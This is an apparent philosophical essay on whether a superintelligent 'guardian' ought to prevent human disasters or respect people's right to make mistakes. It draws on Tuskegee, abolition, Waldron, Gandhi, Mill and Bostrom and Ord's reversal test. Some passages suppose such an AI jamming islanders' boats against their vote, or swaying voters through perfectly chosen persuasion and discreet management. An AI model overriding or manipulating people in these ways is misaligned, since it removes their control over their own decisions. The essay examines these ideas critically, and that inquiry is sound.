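The Belmont Report came from the wrong done to the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 the United States Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the disease did without treatment. It told them they had "bad blood" and let them believe they were receiving care. By the late 1940s penicillin was the standard cure, but the researchers kept it from them. The men couldn't object to an experiment they didn't know about, but doctors could have, because the researchers published their findings in medical journals for decades. Irwin Schatz, a doctor,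 protested by letter in 1965 and got no reply. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service, complained in 1966, but a panel decided in 1969 to continue the study.

The Tuskegee syphilis study ended after Peter Buxtun took the story to the press in 1972. Congress set up a national commission in 1974, and its Belmont Report, published in 1979, based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. If a guardian had told the men the truth in 1932, they could have refused to take part without any such report, and the study could have ended before it hurt anyone. The Belmont Report might then not have been written.

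Tuskegee also shows how little the United States had learned from the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote. Between 1946 and 1948, American public health researchers in Guatemala deliberately exposed prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to sexually transmitted diseases without their consent. Many American doctors thought the Code was meant for Nazis and had little to do with their own work.

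### Arguments that came first, and disasters that taught nothing

Some moral insights needed no catastrophe. Jeremy Bentham's *Offences Against One's Self*, written in about 1785, when courts could hang men for sodomy, is the first known argument for reforming England's laws on homosexuality. Bentham argued that sex between men did not weaken them or threaten marriage or the population, and he pointed out how common it had been in ancient Greece and Rome. But he suppressed the essay for fear of public outrage. England hanged two men for sodomy as late as 1835, and Parliament did not legalise private sex between men over 21 until 1967. Louis Crompton published his edition of the essay in 1978.

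At least one victim had reached the same conclusion before Bentham, though. When London constables arrested William Brown in 1726, he told them he saw no crime in using his own body as he pleased. Bentham's essay is good evidence that a person can reach the right conclusion by thinking about an ordinary injustice, without a disaster to prompt it, but it also shows that reaching the conclusion may change nothing.

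In her interview, Anderson says attitudes later changed in large part because gay people decided to come out. Many people then discovered that they already loved or trusted someone gay. Her interviewer mentions the Supreme Court justice Lewis Powell, who told a trusted clerk that he didn't know any gay people, unaware that the clerk was gay. In 1986 Powell cast a deciding vote to uphold Georgia's sodomy law. The clerk had good reason to hide that he was gay. A guardian couldn't have told Powell without betraying the clerk, but it could have made it safer for the clerk to tell him.

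Governments have occasionally acted before harm occurred. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely in battle. But their knowledge of earlier wars, including the gas attacks of the First World War, made the harm easy to imagine.

More often, early arguments brought no change. According to the Open University, Jean Bodin called for the abolition of slavery in the 1570s, and Antonio Vieira did so in the 1650s. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* quotes an edict from the third century BCE in which the Indian emperor Ashoka forbade the slaughter of animals in his domain. More than two thousand years later, people raise animals in factory farms on a vast scale.

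People can also draw the wrong lesson from disasters. After Germany's defeat in 1918, many Germans concluded that Jews and socialists had betrayed the army. Animal Charity Evaluators reports that before 1807, opponents of abolition invoked the threat of slave uprisings far more than supporters did. Anderson reads slave revolts as evidence against slavery, but many British politicians saw the same revolts as a reason to keep it.

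| Wrong | Who had already objected | When the rules changed | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery | Enslaved people, by escaping and rebelling | 1807 (the trade), 1834–38 (slavery) | A movement that Parliament couldn't ignore |
| Nazi persecution and experiments | Bernheim in 1933, the Ravensbrück prisoners in 1943 | 1947–48 | Outside power over the German government |
| Tuskegee study | Schatz in 1965, Buxtun in 1966 | 1972–79 | The truth for the men, and officials willing to stop |
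| England's sodomy laws | Brown in 1726, Bentham in private about 1785 | 1861 (hanging), 1967 (private acts) | A safe way to object in public |

In every case in the table, someone had objected years before the rules changed. The people in charge mostly had enough information, but they were unwilling to listen, or nobody could make them. The men at Tuskegee are the clearest exception, because they lacked information that the researchers already had.

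### What the theories imply for a guardian

The phrase "experiments in living" goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of life as long as they do not injure others. Anderson (1991) explains in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* that these experiments test ideas about what is good against the experience of people who live by them. Mill had lived through one himself. His father raised him on Bentham's principles, and at twenty he fell into a depression that he escaped partly by reading Wordsworth. He came to believe that Bentham's theory, which measured pleasures only by quantity, had left out the imagination and the higher feelings.

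A guardian that followed Mill could warn people about a way of life that would make them miserable, but it would let them try it. It would not have to let them injure anyone else. The slave trade, the camp experiments and the Tuskegee study all injured other people, so Mill's theory gives no reason to have allowed them. Mill's own education is a harder case, because his father ran the experiment and the boy bore the harm.

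Anderson's account suggests that warnings would often fail. Parliament had plenty of warnings about slavery, and slave owners would have learned little from a guardian that their slaves had not already told them. Some people defer to AI advice in experiments, but unlike slave owners, they would not lose a plantation by following it. The guardian might do more good by making the powerful listen, for example by publishing testimony from the captives on every ship or protecting people who organised a boycott.

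Anderson also distrusts simulation. She says that people who consider an imaginary case are simulating deliberation, and that even real deliberation often leads to choices people regret once they have lived with them. This is a strong objection to relying on philosophers' thought experiments, but a weaker one to relying on a superintelligence, which might also predict the regret. Still, a prediction couldn't supply people's agreement. If morality consists of principles that people can accept together, a forecast that Jamaicans would accept some labour law is evidence for the law, but it is not the same as their accepting it.

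If a guardian had prevented slavery, later generations would have lost something of value. Anderson points out that American feminism grew out of abolitionism and that campaigners still use the abolitionists' methods. People who had never known slavery might also be slow to recognise a new form of it. But they would still have had unfair landlords and bad laws to organise against, and could have developed many of the same methods with much less suffering.

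Her emphasis on resistance is hard to apply to victims who can't resist, such as infants, animals and people not yet born. Many countries have laws to protect them, so other people must have come to care about them without facing resistance from them. A guardian could be especially useful to such victims, because it could speak for them before anyone else did.

Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, measures moral progress by the problems people have solved rather than by their closeness to a final truth. His method in *Moral Progress* (2021), which he calls "democratic contractualism", begins with complaints from people who find their situation intolerable. Representatives of everyone affected then discuss the complaint, with accurate information and a willingness to see things from each other's point of view. Kitcher thinks much past progress was slow and depended on luck because societies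 had no such method, so he wants institutions that find complaints early. On this account, the long delays in the table are failures of method, and a guardian that brought complaints to people who would rather not hear them would speed up progress without requiring a new disaster.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) uses Kitcher's theory to examine whether using a good method is part of moral progress as well as a means to it. If it is, a guardian that simulated the whole discussion overnight and announced the result would leave out part of the progress. If the method matters only for its results, people would lose nothing by accepting the announcement, provided they understood it and could trust it.

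Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, give the strongest reason to doubt that disasters improve people. They call inclusive morality, which extends concern beyond one's own group, a "luxury good" that needs very favourable conditions to spread widely and last. In their view, physical danger, disease, fierce competition between groups, and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation between them are hostile to inclusion. They think gains can erode if such conditions return, or if enough people come to believe they have.

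A guardian that prevented famines, epidemics and wars would then create the conditions in which people are most likely to become more inclusive. The post-war codes are consistent with this, even though they followed one of the most dangerous periods in history, because the people who wrote them were mostly judges and diplomats working in safety after the fighting had ended, with new institutions to work in. Under Buchanan and Powell's theory, however, comfort and time would not be enough. They say that the recent trend towards inclusion is not inevitable and perhaps not even probable, and they want societies to put more effort into improving how people form moral beliefs.

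Other philosophers think moral progress comes mostly from ordinary reasoning, which would help a guardian that preferred to persuade people. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine the most developed version of this view, by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell. Kumar and Campbell argue that people improve their morals when they notice that they are treating similar cases differently. Their evidence comes from experiments using runaway trolley cases, in which people judge two ways of saving five people, one that involves pushing someone to his death and one that kills him as a side effect. People are more likely to judge the two alike if they consider the pushing case first. Kumar and Campbell infer that they are correcting an inconsistency.

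Rehren and Blunden reply that there are other plausible explanations, and that trolley problems provide little evidence about how people came to accept women or gay people as equals. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. But they discuss only reasoning that changes many people's minds directly. Reasoning could also convince a few people whose views then spread through law, prestige or conformity. Bentham's essay might have worked this way if he had shown it to the right people.

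### The comparison that nobody ran

To show that a disaster was necessary for some improvement, a historian would need to know what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe a twentieth century in which Hitler died in 1932 and see whether the United Nations, or something like it, still adopted a declaration of rights.

In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown says that the American Revolution made the British antislavery movement possible but did not cause it. American patriots and their British opponents had blamed each other for slavery, which made it a political issue. His claim leaves open whether another dispute could have done the same a generation later.

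Brown also argues that abolition was not inevitable. Slavery existed in ancient Greece, Rome, much of the Islamic world, Korea and China, and slaves in many societies rebelled against it. But according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, a lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. He would expect several such campaigns if abolition had been bound to happen. This is a good argument, but Britain then spread abolition around the world, so any society that might have reached it independently later never got the chance. And even if abolition depended on luck, it doesn't follow that it depended on suffering. Enslaved people had suffered for thousands of years without producing a movement like Britain's.

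The historical examples people remember are also a biased sample. Well-remembered reforms often cite the disasters that prompted them, as the Universal Declaration does. Disasters that led to no reform are easier to forget, and prevented disasters leave almost nothing to remember.

Partial comparisons are still possible. In the 1890s the German dermatologist Albert Neisser injected several women, some of them prostitutes, with serum from syphilis patients without asking them. After a public scandal, the Prussian government issued a directive in 1900 that required informed consent for research that was not meant to treat the patient. Prussia adopted the central rule of the Nuremberg Code after a far smaller wrong, which is strong evidence that no one needed the Nazi camps to discover it. American researchers continued the Tuskegee study for 25 years after the Code, so the camps didn't make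 the rule stick there. This weakens the possible objection that the rule failed in Germany because people needed a greater horror before they would follow it.

A superintelligence might be able to test whether moral progress depended on the war by simulating the twentieth century without it. It would also need to simulate the century with the war, to check that its model reproduced what really happened. If that simulation were detailed enough to be reliable, the people in it might be able to suffer, in which case running it would repeat the harm of the war.

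## A collective right to make mistakes

Even if people could have learned everything they know about morality without harming anyone, they might still have a right to make their own mistakes. Suppose 40,000 people live on an island that depends on cod. They have always limited their catch, and a guardian tells them the stock will collapse within eight years if they lift the limit. They vote 14,000 to 11,000 to lift it anyway, mostly because they want new boats and give little thought to what their children will catch. The guardian could jam the engine of any boat that went over the old limit. This would leave the islanders better off, but many would say it was none of the guardian's business.

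### How someone can have a right to do wrong

In his 1981 paper *A Right to Do Wrong*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people sometimes have a right to do what they ought not to do. Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, lists some of Waldron's examples: a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, a campaign worker who manipulates simple-minded voters, and a man who is rude in a railway carriage. They all behave badly, yet it seems that nobody may force them to stop.

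This is a contradiction only if having a right to do something makes it all right to do. Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes on the paper, resolves the puzzle by distinguishing a liberty from a claim-right. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim-right if other people owe her something, such as not interfering. The lottery winner may have no liberty to keep all the money, because he ought to give some away, and his friends would be correct to call him selfish. He can still have a claim-right that nobody take it from him.

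Waldron also makes the stronger claim that there must be rights to do wrong. Rights protect whole areas of choice, such as speech, because choices in those areas matter to people's integrity and help define who they are. If rights protected no wrong choices, he argues, they would cover only trivial matters and duties, and duties leave nothing to choose. Wright replies that choosing between becoming a philosopher and joining the family business isn't trivial, even though both careers are blameless. Jorgensen (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, agrees that people could shape their lives and characters without a right to do wrong, partly because some permissible acts are morally better than others. Jorgensen thinks people believe in the right out of caution, because wrongly interfering and wrongly holding back carry unequal risks.

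This disagreement matters a great deal if a superintelligence is doing the interfering, because a right based on caution gets weaker as the guardian gets more reliable. Wright's main defence has the same weakness. It holds that people who interfere for someone else's good are bad at predicting the effects on that person, and are often rationalising their own prejudices. Wright allows that an omniscient, benevolent God might know when to interfere. A guardian would not be omniscient, but it could judge this much better than any friend or official. Waldron's argument is less vulnerable, because a choice can help define who someone is even when somebody wiser would have chosen better.

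Wright also offers a defence that doesn't depend on the interferer's mistakes. If a restriction on someone's freedom has to be justifiable to that person, nobody may stop her from doing something harmless just because it is wrong unless she knows that it is wrong. A guardian would then have to convince people that such an act was wrong before stopping them. But people who have thought about an act and feel guilty seem to deserve more protection than people who don't know it is wrong because they don't care, and the defence protects only the second group.

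None of these arguments relies on mistakes being good for people. Wright points out that Waldron doesn't appeal to learning from mistakes, and that a right to do only instructive wrongs would be unworkable, since almost any wrong act might teach someone something or just confuse them. If the islanders' only complaint were that they would miss a lesson, the guardian could answer it by teaching them about cod, but that wouldn't be enough if they have a right to decide.

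### From one person's risks to a nation's

The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from the care of people with intellectual disabilities. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the term of the time, describes a tour of Denmark and Sweden by the director of an association for disabled children in Omaha. Perske thought American carers were smothering people by removing every danger from their lives. When a ten-year-old called Billy got lost in freezing woods near his institution, two teenage residents, Ray and Elmer, had to wait for official approval to join the search. They found him, and the staff then realised that 75 other teenagers could have helped.

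In Örebro, Perske watched a young man with Down's syndrome operate a punch press that could have crushed his hand. In Stockholm, members of a youth club had to find their own way home from unfamiliar parts of the city, and outing leaders might be "called away" so that members had to manage without them. Perske concluded that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". But he asked only for a "fair and prudent share" of normal risk, suited to each person's abilities. In *Dignity of Risk*, Meadours and Gaventa call the right to be in risky situations a foundation of the disability self-determination movement.

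Perske's argument relies partly on comparing disabled people with everyone else. Some local governments required an outside fire escape and special exits if a small group of disabled people moved into a two-storey house, but not if a carer's own family did. If a guardian protected everyone equally, nobody would be insulted by being singled out, and there would be no normal level of risk for people to claim a fair share of. The Stockholm leaders still decided how much risk the members faced, like an able bystander who pretends to have left. Anti-colonial leaders wanted to make such decisions themselves, for a whole nation.

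Gandhi wrote in 1931, in a passage collected in *The Gospel Of Freedom*, that freedom is not worth having without "freedom to err and even to sin". He argued that if God gave even the humblest creatures this freedom, no human being, however experienced and able, should take it from another. This answers the claim that the British governed better, because the argument applies however able the rulers are. Later that year he said that every nation is fit to manage its own affairs, "no matter how badly". In December 1947, four months after independence, he made the separate claim that mistakes are useful, saying that making and correcting them was the proper way to progress.

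The best-known version of the idea comes from Manuel Quezon, later president of the Philippine Commonwealth. He preferred "a government run like hell by Filipinos" to a heavenly one run by Americans, because a Filipino government, however bad, might be improved. People usually leave out the reason, but The Long View's *That most famous phrase* (2025) gives the full wording. The sources cited in *Remembering Quezon* date the remark to about 1922. Quezon repeated it in a 1939 speech, but denied that Filipinos would govern like hell or that any foreigners could govern like heaven. He reminded his audience of the concentration camps in Batangas early in the American occupation, and of a law that had jailed tenant farmers for leaving a landlord while in debt.

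Colonial rulers were neither benevolent nor wiser than the people they ruled, so anyone who wanted them gone had good reasons besides a right to err. Quezon never had to choose between hell and heaven, so his remark doesn't show that he would have rejected a government that really was like heaven. But his reason suggests one doubt about such a government, which is that people might have no way to correct a guardian's rule if it turned out to have a fault. Gandhi's argument applies more directly, since a guardian would also be less than God. He also warned that golden shackles are worse than iron ones because people forget they are wearing them, and this warning applies to a guardian because its rule would be very comfortable.

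John Stuart Mill also argues that outsiders should usually let a people struggle for itself, but for a different reason. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), he says that a free country should generally not help another people overthrow its own native rulers, because the only reliable test of whether people are ready for free institutions is whether enough of them will "brave labour and danger" to win them. If foreigners hand them liberty, he argues, it will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", because some general or group of conspirators will soon take it away. He adds that people become attached to what they have fought for, and learn during the fight to put their country's interest above their own.

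This is a prediction about what lasts, so a guardian might be able to get around it by giving a people free institutions and then stopping every conspirator forever. Mill says he would accept the case for intervening if it really gave people their freedom. But he also thought that no people stays free unless its own determination keeps it free, and a people whose guardian did all the defending might never develop it.

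Mill allows several exceptions, such as helping a people against a foreign conqueror or imposing a compromise in a deadlocked civil war. A guardian that followed these rules could keep other countries' armies off the island but would leave the fishing vote alone. Yet Mill applied the rules only to "civilized" nations. He wrote that "barbarians" have no rights as a nation except to treatment that may fit them to become one. A superintelligence could easily put all of humanity in that category. Gandhi's "no matter how badly" is the better principle because it doesn't let the stronger party decide who is fit for self-government.

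Stilz (2021) argues in *Reply to My Critics* that a state sometimes has a right against outside interference even when its decisions are unjust, because outsiders should respect a legitimate procedure through which its members govern themselves. On this view, the guardian owes respect to the island's vote rather than to its fishing policy, and would owe much less if someone had rigged the vote. The islanders might also object that the guardian dominates them or that they never consented to it, but they could make both objections even if it never overruled them.

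Stilz's argument is harder to extend to humanity as a whole, which has no common procedure for making decisions. If three governments start a nuclear war, or one company releases a dangerous technology, saying that humanity made a mistake is misleading. Most people had no part in the choice, so a guardian that blocked the choice would not be overruling them.

### Victims, outsiders and people not yet born

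The island's vote will hurt many of the 11,000 people who voted to keep the limits. Wellman (2021), in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, accepts that individuals have a claim against interference when they do something permissible that reflects badly on them. But he denies that this claim covers acts that violate other people's rights. William Galston placed the same limit on Waldron's thesis in 1983. If no islander has a right to wrong her neighbour, 14,000 islanders can't acquire one by adding up their individual rights. Wellman also doubts that the value of collective self-determination can give them such a right.

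Stilz and Wellman disagree most sharply about unjust laws produced by a fair procedure. Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, suggests a limit that might help settle such cases. On this view, rights protect acts whose morality people can reasonably dispute, but not acts that are unquestionably wrong. The islanders could reasonably disagree about how to weigh present income against future catches, but they could not reasonably vote to let one village starve. A superintelligence might find very few human disagreements reasonable, so the standard would have to be what people can reasonably dispute given what they are able to understand.

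Gandhi hoped for a constitution that would give India "if need be, the right to sin", but in the same passage he said there could be no room in India for untouchability. These statements are consistent if he meant that Indians should abolish it themselves. But if the majority refused, people born untouchable would keep suffering from a practice that a guardian could have ended in a day.

The right to make mistakes is weakest when the mistakes harm outsiders. Suppose a neighbouring island fishes the same cod but had no vote. Wellman argues that even if self-determination let a state wrong its own citizens, it would give no protection when the state wronged foreigners. Gandhi seems to agree, since he wrote in 1930 that a nation's independence must never menace the equal independence of others. If humanity as a whole holds the right, animals are still outsiders, because they suffer from human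 decisions and have no say in them.

Like the neighbours, the islanders' future children didn't vote, but they will inherit the right to decide when they grow up. Quezon's reason for preferring self-government applies to them, because they can repeal their parents' bad laws. However, they can't bring back the cod if their parents fish it to extinction.

### A guardian that stops only irreversible disasters

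Gandhi's method of correcting mistakes works only if someone is left to correct them. A disaster that killed everyone on the island would also end their right to govern themselves. People who value that right therefore have a reason to want a guardian that prevents only irreversible disasters.

How often the guardian would intervene depends on what counts as irreversible. A fisherman's death on one of the new boats is irreversible too. If every death counted, the guardian would have to intervene in most wars and many industries, and people would have few serious mistakes left to make. If it intervened only when a group would lose the power to choose again, it would have let the Atlantic slave trade continue. Having it also prevent grave violations of individual rights would solve that problem, and Wellman's argument supports doing so. People could still adopt a bad currency, build an ugly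 capital or ruin their fishing industry for a decade. This freedom is much narrower than a right to sin, but it covers most of what governments ordinarily decide.

Suppose the guardian waits until the cod have fallen to the lowest level from which they can recover, then announces what it is doing and stops the boats until the stock has grown back. The islanders have had six bad years through their own fault, and they still decide everything else, including who may fish first when the ban ends. This would respect most of their right to make mistakes. It would respect less of that right if the guardian acted in secret, because the islanders would conclude that cod can survive any amount of fishing, or if it kept expanding what it counted as irreversible. Families who went hungry during those six years could still reasonably ask why the guardian waited.

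### Advising, warning and declining to help

A right against interference doesn't forbid every kind of influence. One student quoted in the Pomona College notes objected that a man making a racist speech may have a right against being bludgeoned, but not against being talked over. If the student is right, Waldron has shown only that people who do wrong have a right against certain kinds of interference. Mill similarly allowed free countries to voice moral support for foreign rebels. So the guardian may tell the islanders that their plan is foolish. But if it also talked patiently with each voter every evening, choosing its words perfectly, it could win any vote it liked, and the voters would have little real say.

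Some philosophers worry even about honest persuasion. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to make transformative choices, such as whether to become a parent, without others trying to persuade them either way. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* rejects this right because it would cover many choices that aren't transformative and couldn't hold for many that are. But it agrees that trying to persuade people about such choices is justified much less often than we usually assume. If the islanders were deciding whether to give up fishing, and with it much of their way of life, the guardian might do better to answer their questions than to campaign for either option.

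A warning is easier to justify than a campaign. If the guardian had withheld the forecast about the cod, the islanders wouldn't have known what they were choosing, and the vote would have been less their own. A threat is different because it changes people's options in order to control which one they choose.

The guardian may also decline to help, since the islanders' right not to be stopped doesn't include a right to have the guardian build their bigger boats. But if they already depend on the guardian for food and electricity, cutting those off after the vote would work as a threat, even though the guardian would only be withholding help.

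In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) defends similar restraint for AI, arguing that a superintelligence should seek approval from people, and from other AIs with different views, before it does what it thinks best. It could argue its case without manipulating anyone, like a professor who knows far more about Kant than the students but accepts that one of them might be right. Schwitzgebel argues mostly from fallibility, which is closer to Jorgensen's approach than to Waldron's, and doesn't claim that humanity has a right to err. Savulescu and Persson, who deny that autonomy includes any right to commit atrocities, would presumably reject such a right for humanity if it included atrocities.

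Schwitzgebel also imagines a Daoist superintelligence that leaves people alone, even when nature's course is painful, because it values them as a nature lover values wild animals. A reader objected that it might preserve people like a landscape, against their wishes, or manage them so discreetly that they thought they had done everything themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Unlike wild animals, people can say whether they want help, and they can waive a right they don't want to use. If the islanders voted to have the guardian enforce their fishing limits, it couldn't refuse by citing their right to make mistakes.

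## The charge that valuing struggle defends needless suffering

Islanders who fish out their own cod have at least voted to do it, but the children with the hereditary disease never agreed to wait while twelve researchers spent four more years looking for a cure that a guardian already had. If the disease kills 300 children a year, 1,200 die during the wait, or a hundred for every researcher who shares in the discovery. Anyone who wants the guardian to keep quiet so that the team can have its achievement has to defend letting other people's children die for it.

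The complaint concerns how the guardian uses people as well as how many die. A principle that goes back to Kant forbids treating a person merely as a means to someone else's good. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown so that a trainee can practise does something worse than one who negligently falls asleep, because his plan depends on somebody being in trouble. The guardian's plan depends on children being sick in the same way, since otherwise there would be no cure to find. If the guardian allowed a massacre so that later generations would learn to hate massacres, it would be using the victims' deaths to teach them.

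A defender of struggle could answer that the guardian didn't cause the disease. That would be a better excuse if a rescue required a sacrifice, or if the guardian had nothing to gain from the suffering. If the children suddenly recovered by themselves, a guardian that had held back to give the researchers an achievement would see its plan spoiled, while one that had held back because it thought it had no right to interfere would be delighted. So the charge of using people counts against arguments from the value of struggle, and much less against arguments from a right to self-government.

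Sometimes the person who suffers is also the one who grows. A climber who falls off the same route for two years may decide it was worth it, and she is the right person to judge. But a three-year-old who dies of a hereditary disease doesn't learn anything from it. Survivors of a war may say it made them wiser, but the people who died in it can't give their view. Religious writers who argue that God permits evil so that souls can grow also face the objection that some victims gain nothing from their suffering, though these writers can promise the victims compensation after death.

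Bayesian Investor's *Book review: Deep Utopia* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines aliens who want to preserve Earth's "psychopath killers" and death squads as part of its natural splendour. Bostrom calls this "appallingly callous". He was criticising people who romanticise wild nature. A guardian that cared about human growth would have a better motive than the aliens, but that difference would be hard to explain to someone facing a death squad.

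### The reversal test

Most people who feel uneasy about a guardian suspect that life would be worse if it corrected all our serious failures, though they don't want massacres. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to check whether this unease comes from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

They describe a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with frequent power cuts, 58.3 per cent chose their existing service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.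 Other evidence for status quo bias has held up fairly well. According to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four decision problems from a classic study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser and found strong support for the bias in three.

Bostrom and Ord developed their test for a debate about human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to make everyone cleverer, even by a safe method. Bostrom and Ord ask whether these people also think it would be bad to make everyone less clever. If so, they believe human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were one. People who hold this view should therefore be able to explain why our level is optimal,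 and if they can't, we have reason to suspect bias. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the test with a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. Someone who opposes both raising it to 70 and lowering it to 50 should be able to explain why 60 is better than either.

We can apply the test to the share of serious human failures that nobody corrects. Suppose that inspectors, courts and police stop 60 of every 100 serious failures in time, such as badly designed bridges, fraudulent drug trials and planned massacres, and nobody stops the other 40. A guardian offers to reduce the number of uncorrected failures from 40 to 20. A defender of struggle objects that people would have less at stake and less to learn from.

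Raising the number to 60, perhaps by dismissing a third of the bridge inspectors, ought to give people more at stake and more to learn from, but almost nobody would agree to it. She then has to explain why 40 is right, even though the number depends on how many inspectors past governments happened to hire and how good their instruments are. It was presumably higher a century ago, and people could have defended that level with the same arguments.

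Someone can pass the test by wanting a change in the unpopular direction. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks people should be open to what they haven't chosen. Bostrom and Ord say he may pass, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they have now. Someone who thought the world had become too safe could pass in the same way, though people who say this about playgrounds have only minor injuries in mind.

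The President's Council on Bioethics came close to testing its own worry that much longer lives might be worth less. It noted that this could also be a reason to want shorter lives, but said it wouldn't favour shortening them and, as Bostrom and Ord complain, dropped the subject.

### The double reversal test

Someone may accept that today's level of intelligence isn't ideal but argue that changing it would be too disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test takes such worries into account. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will cause everyone mild brain damage, and that scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, and unless someone intervenes, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident.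 It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But people then end up just as they would have if they had enhanced themselves without the accident, so there is a strong case that this would have been good too.

Philosophical Disquisitions points out that "the status quo" can mean the current level of something or whatever will happen if nobody acts. These are usually the same, so people can't tell which one they are attached to. In the story, keeping the current level of intelligence requires first taking the therapy and later undoing it. People who would do the first but not the second aren't consistently attached to the current level.

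A similar example applies to a guardian. Suppose years of solar storms damage inspectors' instruments, the guardian steps in to restore the old level of failure, and then the storms end.

| Stage (invented figures) | Failures people correct, per 100 | Failures the guardian corrects | Failures left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Storms damage the instruments | 40 | 0 | 60 |
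| The guardian steps in | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| The storms end | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Hardly anyone would object to the guardian's help during the storms. Afterwards, people would have to decide whether to ask it to stop. If they think it should continue, they should also think it would have been good if the guardian had corrected those 20 failures before the storms began.

The defender can reply, as opponents of enhancement cannot, that emergency help usually ends with the emergency, and that sending a guardian away is much more normal than poisoning a reservoir. Soldiers who rescue people from a flood go home when the water falls. But they go home because they have other work, because keeping them costs money, and because a town may not want an army running it. None of these reasons depends on hardship being good for the town. If the guardian is safe and costs nothing, the defender's reason for dismissing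 it would have to be what people would gain from 20 more failures. Not wanting to be ruled is also a serious reason to dismiss it, but it has nothing to do with the value of struggle.

Both tests concern consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether people also have rights that limit what anyone may do for the sake of good results, so the tests can't refute a collective right to make mistakes. Bostrom and Ord also mostly set aside the idea, held by many defenders of achievement, that an outcome's value may depend on how it came about. These defenders would rather people got the number down to 20 by becoming more careful than have a guardian do it for them, which explains why someone might welcome better inspectors and still dislike a guardian. This preference doesn't justify staying at 40 when people can't reach 20 by themselves, unless the difference between the two ways of getting there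 matters more than the deaths.

### Ways of meeting the test

Bostrom and Ord discuss four arguments for keeping something at its present level, and they think all four fail when applied to intelligence. Only one of the four is much help to a defender of struggle.

Evolution can explain why some quantities are about right. A human heart, for example, is probably a good size for the body, because people with badly sized hearts would have left fewer descendants. But evolution favours reproduction over good lives, and it fitted people to conditions that have changed, which is why a taste for sugar is now a danger. The share of failures that nobody corrects also isn't an inherited trait. A defender could say that human motivation evolved in a dangerous world and may need danger to work properly. But our ancestors faced far more danger than most people do now, so this argument would imply that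 we need more disasters than we have today.

The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement, even though metric ones are better, because switching would be disruptive. A guardian's arrival would be disruptive too. Surgeons and engineers would lose the purpose of their careers, as some mathematicians felt they had in 2026. But the disruption happens once, while the benefit continues, and children born afterwards would never have had the old careers. The disruption is a reason to help people adjust. It might also be a reason to introduce the guardian slowly, except that during each year of delay people would suffer harm the guardian could have prevented.

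Risk gives the defender a stronger argument. If people stopped practising how to deal with disasters, they might be helpless when the guardian failed. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. Suppose a guardian saves 100,000 lives a year, but dependence on it creates a yearly chance of a collapse that would kill 50 million. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 50,000 lives a year, and the guardian is worth having. If it is 1 in 400, the guardian is not worth having, because the expected loss is 125,000 lives a year, more than the guardian saves.

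So the risk argument can succeed, but it treats struggle as a safeguard, and other safeguards may involve less suffering. Airline pilots, for example, stay prepared for engine failures by practising in simulators, without needing real crashes. The argument also weakens as the guardian becomes more reliable.

The remaining argument relies on a person-affecting view, which says that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. This view could give us a reason not to turn ourselves into very different people, but it works against a defender of struggle. The sick children already exist, so their interests count in full. The people who would learn from a massacre would mostly be born later, and an event that large changes which couples meet and which children they have. Many of those who benefit from the lesson would never have existed without the massacre,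 so on this view their benefit can't justify the killing.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. He says they need to modify their account of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes, and that they overlook a way of meeting this burden.

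The defender cannot prove that exactly 40 failures in 100 is best, just as no one can prove that a soup contains exactly the right amount of salt. It should be enough for her to show that a change would probably do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord also say that their test is less decisive when the proposed change is very large. It is implausible that 40 is better than both 39 and 41, but less implausible that it is better than both 0 and 100. A defender could therefore oppose a guardian that corrected every failure without claiming that today's level is ideal. But she would still have no objection to a guardian that corrected a few more failures than people do now, and then a few more.

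Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. People may reasonably want to save an old theatre even if a builder could replace it with a slightly better one. This argument gives a good reason to preserve surgery as a craft, or the friendships in a laboratory, but not to preserve a disease, since a disease isn't valuable.

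### Experiments with the experience machine

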